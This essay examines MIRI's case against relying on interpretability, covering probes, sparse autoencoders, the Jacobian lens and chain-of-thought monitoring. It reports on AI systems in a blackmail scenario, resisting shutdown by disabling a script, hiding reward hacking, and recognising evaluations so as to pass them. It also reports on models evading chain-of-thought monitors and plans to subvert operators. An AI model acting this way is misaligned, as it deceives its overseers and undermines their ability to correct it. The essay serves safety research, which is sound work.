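# MIRI's case that interpretability cannot make superintelligence safe

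## The safety plan in question and who doubts it

Interpretability is research that tries to read and explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Many researchers hope it will let people find a dangerous AI before it does harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the research is worth doing, but they deny that it can make a superintelligence safe. They define a superintelligence as an AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. The dispute is partly about how well the tools work and partly about what people could do with an accurate reading of a network.

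### Visible numbers, unknown meaning

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. A large model has billions of them, and nobody chooses their values by hand. Developers start from random values and show the network an example, which for a language model is a stretch of text with the next word hidden. They compute a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's guess was. Then they work out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and they move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

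θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L (the gradient) for the list of slopes, one per weight, and η for a small step size. Developers repeat this step an enormous number of times, a procedure called gradient descent. Later stages of training use other measures of success, such as human ratings, instead of prediction of the hidden word, but still use gradients to adjust the weights.

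Nothing in that loop rewards a calculation that a person could follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much of the research on this problem. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training to growing a plant. The grower picks the species, the light and the trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape.

A trained network produces a second set of numbers, its activations, as it processes an input. In a simplified picture from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, the input becomes an array of, say, 100 numbers. The network multiplies this array by a matrix of weights to get a new array of 100 numbers. Even this small matrix is 100 by 100, so it holds 10,000 weights. The network then passes the new array through the next matrix, and repeats this until the last array determines the next word. Each entry in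 these arrays is a "neuron", which "fires" when its value exceeds some threshold, such as zero.

Anyone who has the model can print out all of these numbers, which is far better access than neuroscientists have to a brain. But when Anthropic announced its first map of the concepts inside a commercial model, it remarked that opening the black box doesn't necessarily help, because inside is a long list of numbers. Amodei recounts that when researchers looked at which neurons in language models fire on which topics, a few matched a single word or concept, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap.

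### The tools

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a network's activations. To build a probe for dishonesty, they might collect a thousand honest answers and a thousand dishonest ones, record the activations behind each, and fit a weighted sum that is high for the dishonest ones. A probe takes little compute to run, but it detects only the property that researchers chose to label.

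Sparse autoencoders do without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an array of activations as a mixture of features from a very large stock, under a penalty for using many at once. In the standard version researchers train it to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where h is the original array, ĥ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, fᵢ the strength of feature i, and λ the weight of the penalty. The first term keeps the rewriting accurate and the second keeps it sparse, and with luck each feature then stands for one concept. Amodei's examples include a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and watch what changes. When Anthropic amplified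 the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Circuit tracing follows the connections between features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature. Together, "Texas" and "capital" then trigger "Austin". Circuit tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network performs.

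The last method needs no access to the model's internals. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another AI can read it. This works only to the extent that the model writes down what matters, and Anthropic says its interpretability team wants to find problems such as a gap between a model's stated reasoning and what it is actually doing. Any of these tools becomes a detector once someone sets it to flag unwanted thoughts or statements.

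### Olah's four routes

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is an early and careful account of the plan to make AI safe through interpretability. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote it in 2019 after long exchanges with Olah. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across the board.) Olah pioneered the systematic study of networks' insides. He led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Hubinger stresses that the account is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. It lists four ways interpretability could contribute to safety, in Olah's order of importance.

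Auditing came first. Before releasing a model, developers use every tool they have to check what it learned. If they find something dangerous, they discard the model and try again, which Hubinger calls a mulligan, after the golf term for a free second shot. To measure progress, Olah's team used an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, perhaps so that it classified pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another had to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger attached a condition that is important to MIRI's later argument, which is that the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

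Deliberate design would change how developers build models. If they understood why a model works, they could foresee where it would fail. Olah also expected the habit of understanding to spread. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood do not notice that a structural analysis is missing until they have seen one done.

With feedback on process, people would reward a model during training for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer. Olah and his co-authors themselves recognized the danger that a model trained this way might learn to look right in the interface and so fool the people using it.

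Olah thought the least likely route was to build "microscopes" instead of agents. Developers would train a network only to predict data, then examine its internals to extract what it had learned, and people would decide how to use that knowledge. People use Google Translate for its translations, but a microscope would give linguists access to all the knowledge of language implicit in the model. Olah agreed that such systems would probably lose out to agents, and he put most of his hopes on the other routes.

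### The plan as Amodei put it in 2025

Amodei's essay is largely the auditing route, scaled up to the strategy of a leading AI company. He wants a "brain scan" for models, comparable to medical magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and he describes using it as a doctor would: scan, prescribe a treatment, scan again to see whether it worked. Combined with Olah's mulligan, the plan has these steps:

1. Developers scan a model with interpretability tools, ideally throughout its development and in any case before release.
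2. They look for what good behaviour can hide, such as a tendency to deceive, a drive for power, or a plan against the people in charge of the model.
3. If they find it, they treat the model with the usual methods of training and scan it again, or they refuse to run it.

The best reason to want interpretability is that behavioural tests alone can't reliably find a model's faults. A deceptive model may pass them by behaving well. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him, which may reveal something but is clearly unreliable. He also had some early evidence that interpretability helps. In an experiment at Anthropic, a "red team" planted a fault in a model, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

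Amodei anticipates an objection that MIRI had been making for years, that developers could spoil the scan by training on it. In machine learning, a test set is a batch of examples that developers keep out of training to get an unbiased grade. Amodei proposes to treat interpretability as the test set for alignment, which means getting a capable AI to pursue what its builders intend, even in situations they did not foresee. He therefore argues that developers of important models should be very hesitant to train directly on what the tools report. He also advises against consulting the scan too often during one training run, because every look that changes the training leaks a little information about the test. He concedes that even the cycle of scanning and treating uses up some of the scan's independence. The hopeful side is divided on this point, since Amodei's advice is hard to reconcile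 with Olah's feedback on process.

The plan also doesn't need complete success to be useful. Amodei says that every advance improves people's ability to diagnose models, and that interpretability is only one safeguard among others. He also sees a political use for it, because truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", and he thinks looking inside a model is the most likely way to get such evidence.

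### The 2027 target and what became of it

The essay appeared on 24 April 2025. The headline *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) mentioned only the first of two dates Amodei gave. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI", reliable even for very advanced systems, within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, the "MRI" could easily come after the systems for which it is most needed, which is why he called the situation a race.

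Anthropic does not seem to have explicitly revised the 2027 target, but it has set and then dropped a more modest one. In February 2026 the company committed to using interpretability in its checks on new models by 1 October, to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) quotes this commitment and says the company had only moderate confidence in it, compared with high confidence in the rest of the goal, partly because applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the release schedule allowed. On 19 October the company retired the whole goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. The update on that decision in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. That is progress, though including such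 evidence in a report does not mean it adds much.

Anthropic's interpretability team was changing direction during the same year. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks, but over the past year had turned more towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons included actual misbehaviour by AI systems that needed investigating, and the concern that models increasingly reason without writing it down. The team has retreated from seeking a complete account, but its new direction may still suit the 2027 target well enough, since detecting most problems never strictly required one.

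Amodei has begun to ask for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He would use some of that time for interpretability, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) kept the 2025 plan but put more weight on holding models back. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

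### Yudkowsky, Soares and their case

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, and Soares is its president. For much of its history it worked on the mathematics of artificial agents, but in recent years it has mainly warned the public and governments about superintelligence.

The two men have made their case against relying on interpretability in several places. In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed the prospects for safe AI in an online chat with invited participants, and MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which MIRI hosts in a version with a newer introduction; points 25 to 33 cover transparency and interpretability. Soares added two posts in 2023, *Deep Deceptiveness* and *If interpretability research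 goes well, it may get dangerous*. Their joint book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. Its eleventh chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, discusses where interpretability fits in, and further questions and answers are online.

They conclude that interpretability may show people that an AI is dangerous but will not enable them to build a safe superintelligence with the methods and time they have. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that alignment is impossible, and he thinks human scientists could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. His standard of safety is also low, since he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks developers will not get the retries, because the first serious failure with a sufficiently capable system kills everyone. Developers could fix the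 fault behind such a failure only if the audit caught it beforehand.

Several separate arguments lead Yudkowsky and Soares to this conclusion, and a reader can accept some and reject others:

- People cannot read enough of a network to answer the question that counts, which Yudkowsky phrases as "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"
- Finding a dangerous plan in one system does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system without one.
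- Training a model against a detector favours bad thoughts that the detector misses, along with better thoughts.
- A model may come to deceive people without ever having a thought that looks deceptive.
- Tools and fixes that work on weak systems may fail on a system smarter than the people inspecting it.
- If one developer heeds a warning and stops, a less careful one may go ahead.
- A better understanding of networks may help people build more capable AI sooner.

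## How much of a model's thinking can be read

Yudkowsky wants interpretability to show whether an AI is planning to kill people. The first argument against relying on it is that nobody knows how to work that out from the numbers inside the network. In point 25 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that people have no idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of where a layer focuses its attention don't help answer a question about plans. In point 33, he adds that he expects the thoughts behind the numbers to be so alien that little would translate into human terms, even if people could see them. He gave GPT-3 as an example in 2022.

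Better tools could overcome the first difficulty. The second would limit any tool that reports its results in concepts people already have.

### Why MIRI thinks the field has so far to go

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title question with a flat no. Researchers in the field largely agree. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a briefing to the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false.

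Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to being able to deal with AI's main problems. That range spans a factor of 100, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what they are measuring, so no experiment could confirm or refute their guess. They also guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 percent as many people and 0.01 percent as much funding as the work of making AI more capable. Some of the remaining distance may therefore be due to neglect. They would still like a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field.

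Yudkowsky and Soares judge interpretability against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say what every number in it meant, and they could predict with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. Interpretability researchers usually know less about a model, more like a biochemist who suspects that a certain protein is involved in Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the field has made AI models less than one-thousandth as legible as Deep Blue, though they admit that they didn't calculate this figure.

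Deep Blue is an odd standard for a question about plans, though, because understanding every part of a system doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict what it will do. Deep Blue's engineers had that understanding and still could not have predicted its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Even partial knowledge of a system might be enough to show that it is aiming at something in particular.

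Two other objections in the supplement are more useful, because one can check research against them. The first is that researchers mostly study activations rather than weights. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as asking what an AI is thinking, rather than the harder question of why it is thinking that. The difference matters for prediction, because activations show what a network computes on the inputs someone has tried, while the weights determine what it would compute on all the others.

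MIRI also argues that people understand AI at the wrong level of abstraction. A car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The laws of physics govern it completely, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields. Similarly, a person may know everything about weights, activations and gradient descent and still be perplexed when an AI does something unexpected.

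### What features and circuits have explained

Features and circuits are attempts to find the mechanisms inside a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders because they might provide an interpretable version of any activation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, gives a frank account of the results.

Sparse autoencoders worked on the largest models, and researchers found designs that reproduced the activations more accurately. But the reconstruction always leaves a remainder, and the team sees no sign that it will go away. Nobody knows how to tell from the remainder's size what the features miss. A small remainder might be noise, or it might contain what an inspector is looking for.

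The team learned more by testing the tool on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from sparse features would work better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor when researchers used features to make a model unlearn something. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying why models make things up found features that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing under discussion. Adjusting these features could make a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. The team concluded that the tool is good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for that topic.

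Circuit tracing addresses part of the "why" question by following how one feature brings about another. Anthropic used it to trace hidden multi-step reasoning, the planning of rhymes, and multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that each circuit diagram covers only one computation on one input, that the underlying features are expensive to train, and that someone still has to work out what each feature means. A collection of such diagrams explains why a model did certain things in certain cases, but falls far short of explaining what the weights would do in a case nobody has tried.

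### Why DeepMind's team lowered its aims

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Nanda, who helped found the field, now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

Google DeepMind gives mostly technical reasons. Networks store overlapping concepts, sometimes spread over several layers, and the methods for separating them leave the remainder described above. When researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, which makes the result harder to interpret. Models have also become harder to study. A current model may write a long chain of thought, choosing each word partly at random, and use other software along the way, so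 no single pass through the network contains the whole computation.

The team now chooses problems that matter for safety, finds a measurable task on today's models that resembles each problem, and tries the simplest method first. It doesn't rule out the ambitious program succeeding with more time and money. Still, one of the best-placed groups in the world tried for a fairly complete reading of a model's thinking and found it out of reach, which supports point 25 better than any guess about the fraction that can be read.

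### A workspace of unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different way of reading activations. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations partway through the network would alter what the model says, immediately or later in the text. On a single prompt the result would depend heavily on the context, so they average over a thousand prompts:

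J = E[∂h′ / ∂h]

Here h stands for the activations at one layer and one text position, h′ for the last layer's activations at the same or a later position, and E for the average over positions and prompts. The result is one matrix J per layer, which maps that layer's activations to the last layer in a single step. The model's own output stage then turns Jh into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

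When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8. It never writes "spider", but the lens shows the word in the middle layers. To check that the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, changing nothing else, and the model answered 6. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this, a swap made the expected new answer the top-ranked one in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These rates are lower than an engineer would want, but the successful swaps are correct predictions of how changing certain numbers changes behaviour, which is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares asked for.

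The experiments also count against the strongest reading of point 33, because at least some of the model's internal representations translate well into human concepts. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in the lens alongside the Chinese answer, and replacing it with "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". But the lens can only show tokens from the model's vocabulary. A concept that people have no word for might appear as unrelated tokens or not at all, and the researchers do find readings they can't make sense of. The lack of clearly alien thoughts in the results is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

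At any one point, the lens shows about 25 tokens active above chance, and together they never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. That figure does not measure how much of the model's thinking can be read, because much of what lies outside the lens seems to be grammar and bookkeeping. Without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction in the activations that represented each hidden middle step, then split it into a part that lens tokens could express and a remainder. The lens-readable part carried only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they held the lens-readable part fixed.

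Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's plain-language summary, compares the readable part to the small share of brain activity that a person has conscious access to. It takes no position on whether models experience anything. The comparison suggests that the lens would miss whatever a model does without having to think about it. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations as it read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model evidently also had information about the passage's language in another form, which the swap did not change.

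Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned thinking passes through the readable part, which is the most important limitation for an inspector. They say that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the readable part, and they can't yet predict which tasks will bypass it.

The researchers tried the lens on something close to Yudkowsky's question. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to company email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut it down that day. Before Sonnet had written a word, the lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. By the end of the prompt, the list included "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution", but in 180 runs over six versions of the scenario, the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers acknowledge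 that the lens lists concepts without showing how the model combines them. The same words could belong to a plan, a fear, or a recognition that the story resembles a thriller.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed these and similar words from the activations, the model called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds. The lens had not clearly shown what the model intended, but it helped the researchers find a tendency that had not been visible in the model's behaviour.

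The lens also detected faults that researchers had deliberately put into models. One model had learned to exploit biases in the automated graders used in training, and to hide this from users. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked the model for 17 times 23. It showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and an older version of the technique showed neither in the faulty model. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

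Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to have published a response to the paper. Their complaint about levels of abstraction applies less to it than to earlier work, since "leverage" and "survival" are much closer to psychology than to physics. Their complaint that researchers study what an AI thinks and not why still applies, because the swaps show that one thought leads to another but not why these weights produce thoughts of blackmail.

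### Reading the chain of thought

A model writes its chain of thought in words, and sometimes reading it is enough to explain what the model did. Google DeepMind describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and was warned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script instead, which looked like an AI trying to preserve itself. The team read the chain of thought and found that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This change was important because it tested the explanation without relying on the model's own account.

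There is also some reason to expect difficult reasoning to show up in the text. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest lens words throughout the middle of the network and gave the model school-level maths problems. Its performance fell much less when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in its internal workspace. If so, a monitor might be able to see long calculations and elaborate plans, even if the model never writes out short ones.

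Yudkowsky doubted that words reveal enough, writing in point 32 of *AGI Ruin* that "words only trace our real thoughts". He was arguing against the idea of building a powerful AI by imitating human text, but the remark also applies to text that a model writes. The workspace experiments support his view for short computations. While copying a sentence about a painting, Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to work out 3² − 2, and "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens but not in the text.

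One experiment comes closer to showing a model misstate its reasoning rather than leave some of it out. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. A person reading only the text would have got the model's preference wrong. But because the researchers wrote the start of the answer, the result doesn't show how often a model misrepresents its reasoning when nobody interferes.

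OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its report on the model describes "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought compared with previous models. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what the model is doing by reading its chain of thought. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the report puts Astra significantly below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. Several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

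OpenAI says that the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the company instructed it to do so, and that overall Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI has also seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the idea that a model can do only short computations without writing them down.

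How long that protection lasts depends partly on how developers build their models. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth". Such a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes anything, which lets it do more reasoning that never becomes text. Forkast also reports that Astra's "controllability" rose from 16.1 percent to 60.9 percent, and treats this as an improvement. If the term has its usual meaning, the ability to shape the chain of thought on instruction, the rise makes monitoring less reliable, because a model that can control what it writes there can also leave out whatever would alarm a reader.

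### How complete the reading has to be

Many researchers would accept most of this but deny that it counts for much against interpretability, because a partial reading can still be useful. Google DeepMind's favourite example is Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The team had derived that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team had a very incomplete understanding of the model but still made a safety test that had stopped working useful again.

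Yudkowsky and Soares accept that partial reading has some value, but they disagree with the optimists about what a clean result would prove. An inspector can raise an alarm after finding one sign of a plot, but can rule out a plot only by knowing that it would have shown up, and no current tool gives that assurance. A thought may be in the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce, may not involve the words that the Jacobian lens can read, or may be short enough never to appear in the chain of thought. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, the original clean result of 0 percent was wrong, and 8 percent may also be too low because the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

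Several tools together should miss less than any one of them, provided they don't all miss the same things. That would reduce the risk without removing it, and people in the field disagree about whether to settle for that. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic complained that large parts of AI safety research are "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment". Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements, and a third expected nothing to "solve" alignment but thought such improvements could still reduce the risk a great deal. They disagree partly about what happens after a miss. If people survive the failures an inspection misses, they can study them and improve the tools, so incomplete reading is a sensible way to make progress. If Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure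 kills everyone, a tool that catches most dangerous systems still improves the odds with each system it inspects, but nobody will be alive to learn from the one it misses.

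## Why finding misalignment does not remove it

If an inspection reveals that a model is planning to deceive its developers, Amodei's plan is for them to try to fix the model and scan it again. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows of a fix that would work. In point 26 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people doesn't enable anyone to build a high-strength system that isn't planning to.

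"Fixing" a model can mean several things. Someone with a faulty model might achieve any of these five:

- detect the fault, which means finding out that the model has it
- locate its mechanism, the weights or activations that produce the bad behaviour
- explain what produced it, such as certain training data or a badly chosen reward
- remove it, so that the model stops misbehaving even in situations nobody has tested
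- put the wanted goal in its place

Detecting a fault in a model, locating its mechanism, removing it, and giving the model the right goal are different tasks, and doing one doesn't guarantee any of the others. Developers can sometimes retrain a model until a fault goes away without locating the mechanism. Removing a fault also doesn't give the model the right goal, since a model that has stopped flattering its users may still not be trying to help them. MIRI argues that interpretability mostly offers detection, while a safe superintelligence needs the right goal.

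### What training can put into a model

In point 17, Yudkowsky argues that current methods offer no general way to give a system particular inner properties, or to verify that it has them. Developers can train only for outer properties, the ones they can observe and put into a loss. This follows from how the loss works, because it depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Write f(x; θ) for the output that a network with weights θ gives for an input x. If two sets of weights produce the same outputs throughout training, they have the same loss:

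f(x; θ₁) = f(x; θ₂) for every training input x ⇒ L(θ₁) = L(θ₂)

One of these networks might be honest, while the other acts honestly only because it has worked out that it is in training. The loss does not favour the honest one.

Developers get whichever solution gradient descent finds. In point 16, Yudkowsky predicts that it will find a misaligned one first, citing human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people don't pursue that as a goal, and many use contraception. This is a real example of an optimization process producing minds with other aims, but it is only one example. Evolution also couldn't inspect and edit brains, so its failure is weak evidence about developers who can inspect and edit their systems.

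According to point 17, developers can neither put a particular inner property into a model nor verify that it is there. Good interpretability tools would let them verify it, but developers would still need a way to put it there. They could penalise the model during training for thoughts that a detector flags, but this may teach it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

A further difficulty, described in point 19, is that people want an AI to care about things in the world, such as whether they are alive and well, but training can reward it only on the basis of data. In Yudkowsky's example, the data come from a webcam, and nobody knows how to score the picture so that every world with a good score is safe for the people outside the camera's view. An AI that aims at the score could get a higher one by taking control of the camera than by looking after anyone.

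### Why the fault may not be a separate part

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss what to do after an alarm in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is "hallucination", a fault people can already detect, in which chatbots make up answers and state them confidently. Yet no engineer is close to understanding exactly which mechanisms cause it, and nobody could remove only the hallucinating parts of a model, if it has such parts at all.

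Researchers can change whether a model makes things up by adjusting the "known facts" features that Google DeepMind's team described. This does not mean they have found a part they could remove without affecting anything else.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect deception to be even harder to remove, because they think it follows from what an AI wants. They argue that a mature AI would have different preferences from its operators and would get more of what it prefers by subverting the operators. The mechanisms that make an AI good at exploiting real advantages in many fields are likely to lead it to exploit this one too.

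Suppose a company values its AI agent because the agent finds ways around obstacles such as missing files and broken software. An operator who intends to change the agent's goals is also an obstacle. If developers deleted the agent's plot against that operator, the agent could come up with another, because it would still have the same preferences and the same skill at getting around obstacles.

Developers would therefore have to change the preferences or get the AI to make an exception for its operators. In point 24 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares the second option to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn this answer in training, but the answer conflicts with everything else it has learned about addition, and he expects the exception to fail on unfamiliar problems.

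This argument depends heavily on the premise that the AI has preferences of its own and pursues them in many different situations. A model may also misbehave because it is confused or imitating a bad character from its training data, and such faults could be much easier to remove. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that alarms might help engineers repair an AI that they had designed carefully from a mature theory of intelligence, but nobody builds modern AIs that way.

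### A repair that earned Yudkowsky's applause

Interpretability does sometimes lead directly to a repair. Yudkowsky describes one in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement on what experts understand about AI. People had noticed that chatbots thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, and the example had spread online. By December 2024 Transluce, an independent research lab, had demonstrated how to debug this error in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model:

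1. The researchers had already collected statistics on which words and sentences most strongly activated each position in the network. They had also trained another AI to summarise the results in English, which gave each position a readable label.
2. They asked the model which number was bigger, and it answered 9.11.
3. They looked for positions that were strongly active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest had labels about the 9/11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses.
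4. These labels suggested an explanation, because 9.11 does come after 9.9 if the numbers are dates or verses.
5. They suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, and the model gave the right answer.

The last step also tested the explanation, because suppressing the activations for dates and verses shouldn't have corrected the error if they had played no part in it. Transluce had used interpretability, without retraining, to locate at least part of the mechanism and fix the error on this question. It had not explained what in training made the model mix up dates and decimals. Suppressing the activations permanently would also be a poor fix, since the model presumably needs them for questions about dates.

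The method works on at least one similar mistake. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement of the lab, a user reported asking the same kind of model how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and it answered zero. The user found active clusters related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those clusters, the model correctly answered two. This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that other errors come from irrelevant associations that someone can find and turn off.

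Yudkowsky applauded hard when Transluce's demonstration ended. He had never before seen anyone find an influence inside a language model's numbers and remove it to fix a problem. But he thought it was only one foot up a thousand-foot mountain. The same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line Python program, and knowing roughly what millions of positions relate to falls short of knowing everything about what one of them means. The demonstration also brought nobody closer to understanding how language models talk like people. Each new generation of models is much more complex, and he doubts that interpretability can catch up at its current pace.

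The comparison with Python shows how little people understand about these models, but it doesn't show that such repairs will stay rare or laborious, since Transluce had automated much of the labelling. A more important limitation for alignment seems to be that the model could apparently compare decimals already, and the repair stopped something from interfering with that ability. If an AI has the wrong goal, it may have no right goal for a repair to uncover.

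### Wentworth's proposal to rewrite the goal

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed a way to put the right goal in. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argues that people with great interpretability tools could align an AI directly by "retargeting the search". A search, in this sense, is a process that considers possible plans and picks a good one for some goal. In simplified form, it chooses

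p* = argmax G(o(p))

where p ranges over the plans it considers, o(p) is the outcome it predicts from plan p, and G scores outcomes by how well they meet the goal. Wentworth would leave the AI's knowledge and planning ability alone and replace G. Developers would find the AI's own concept of whatever they want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. They would then find the search process and rewire it to use that concept as its goal.

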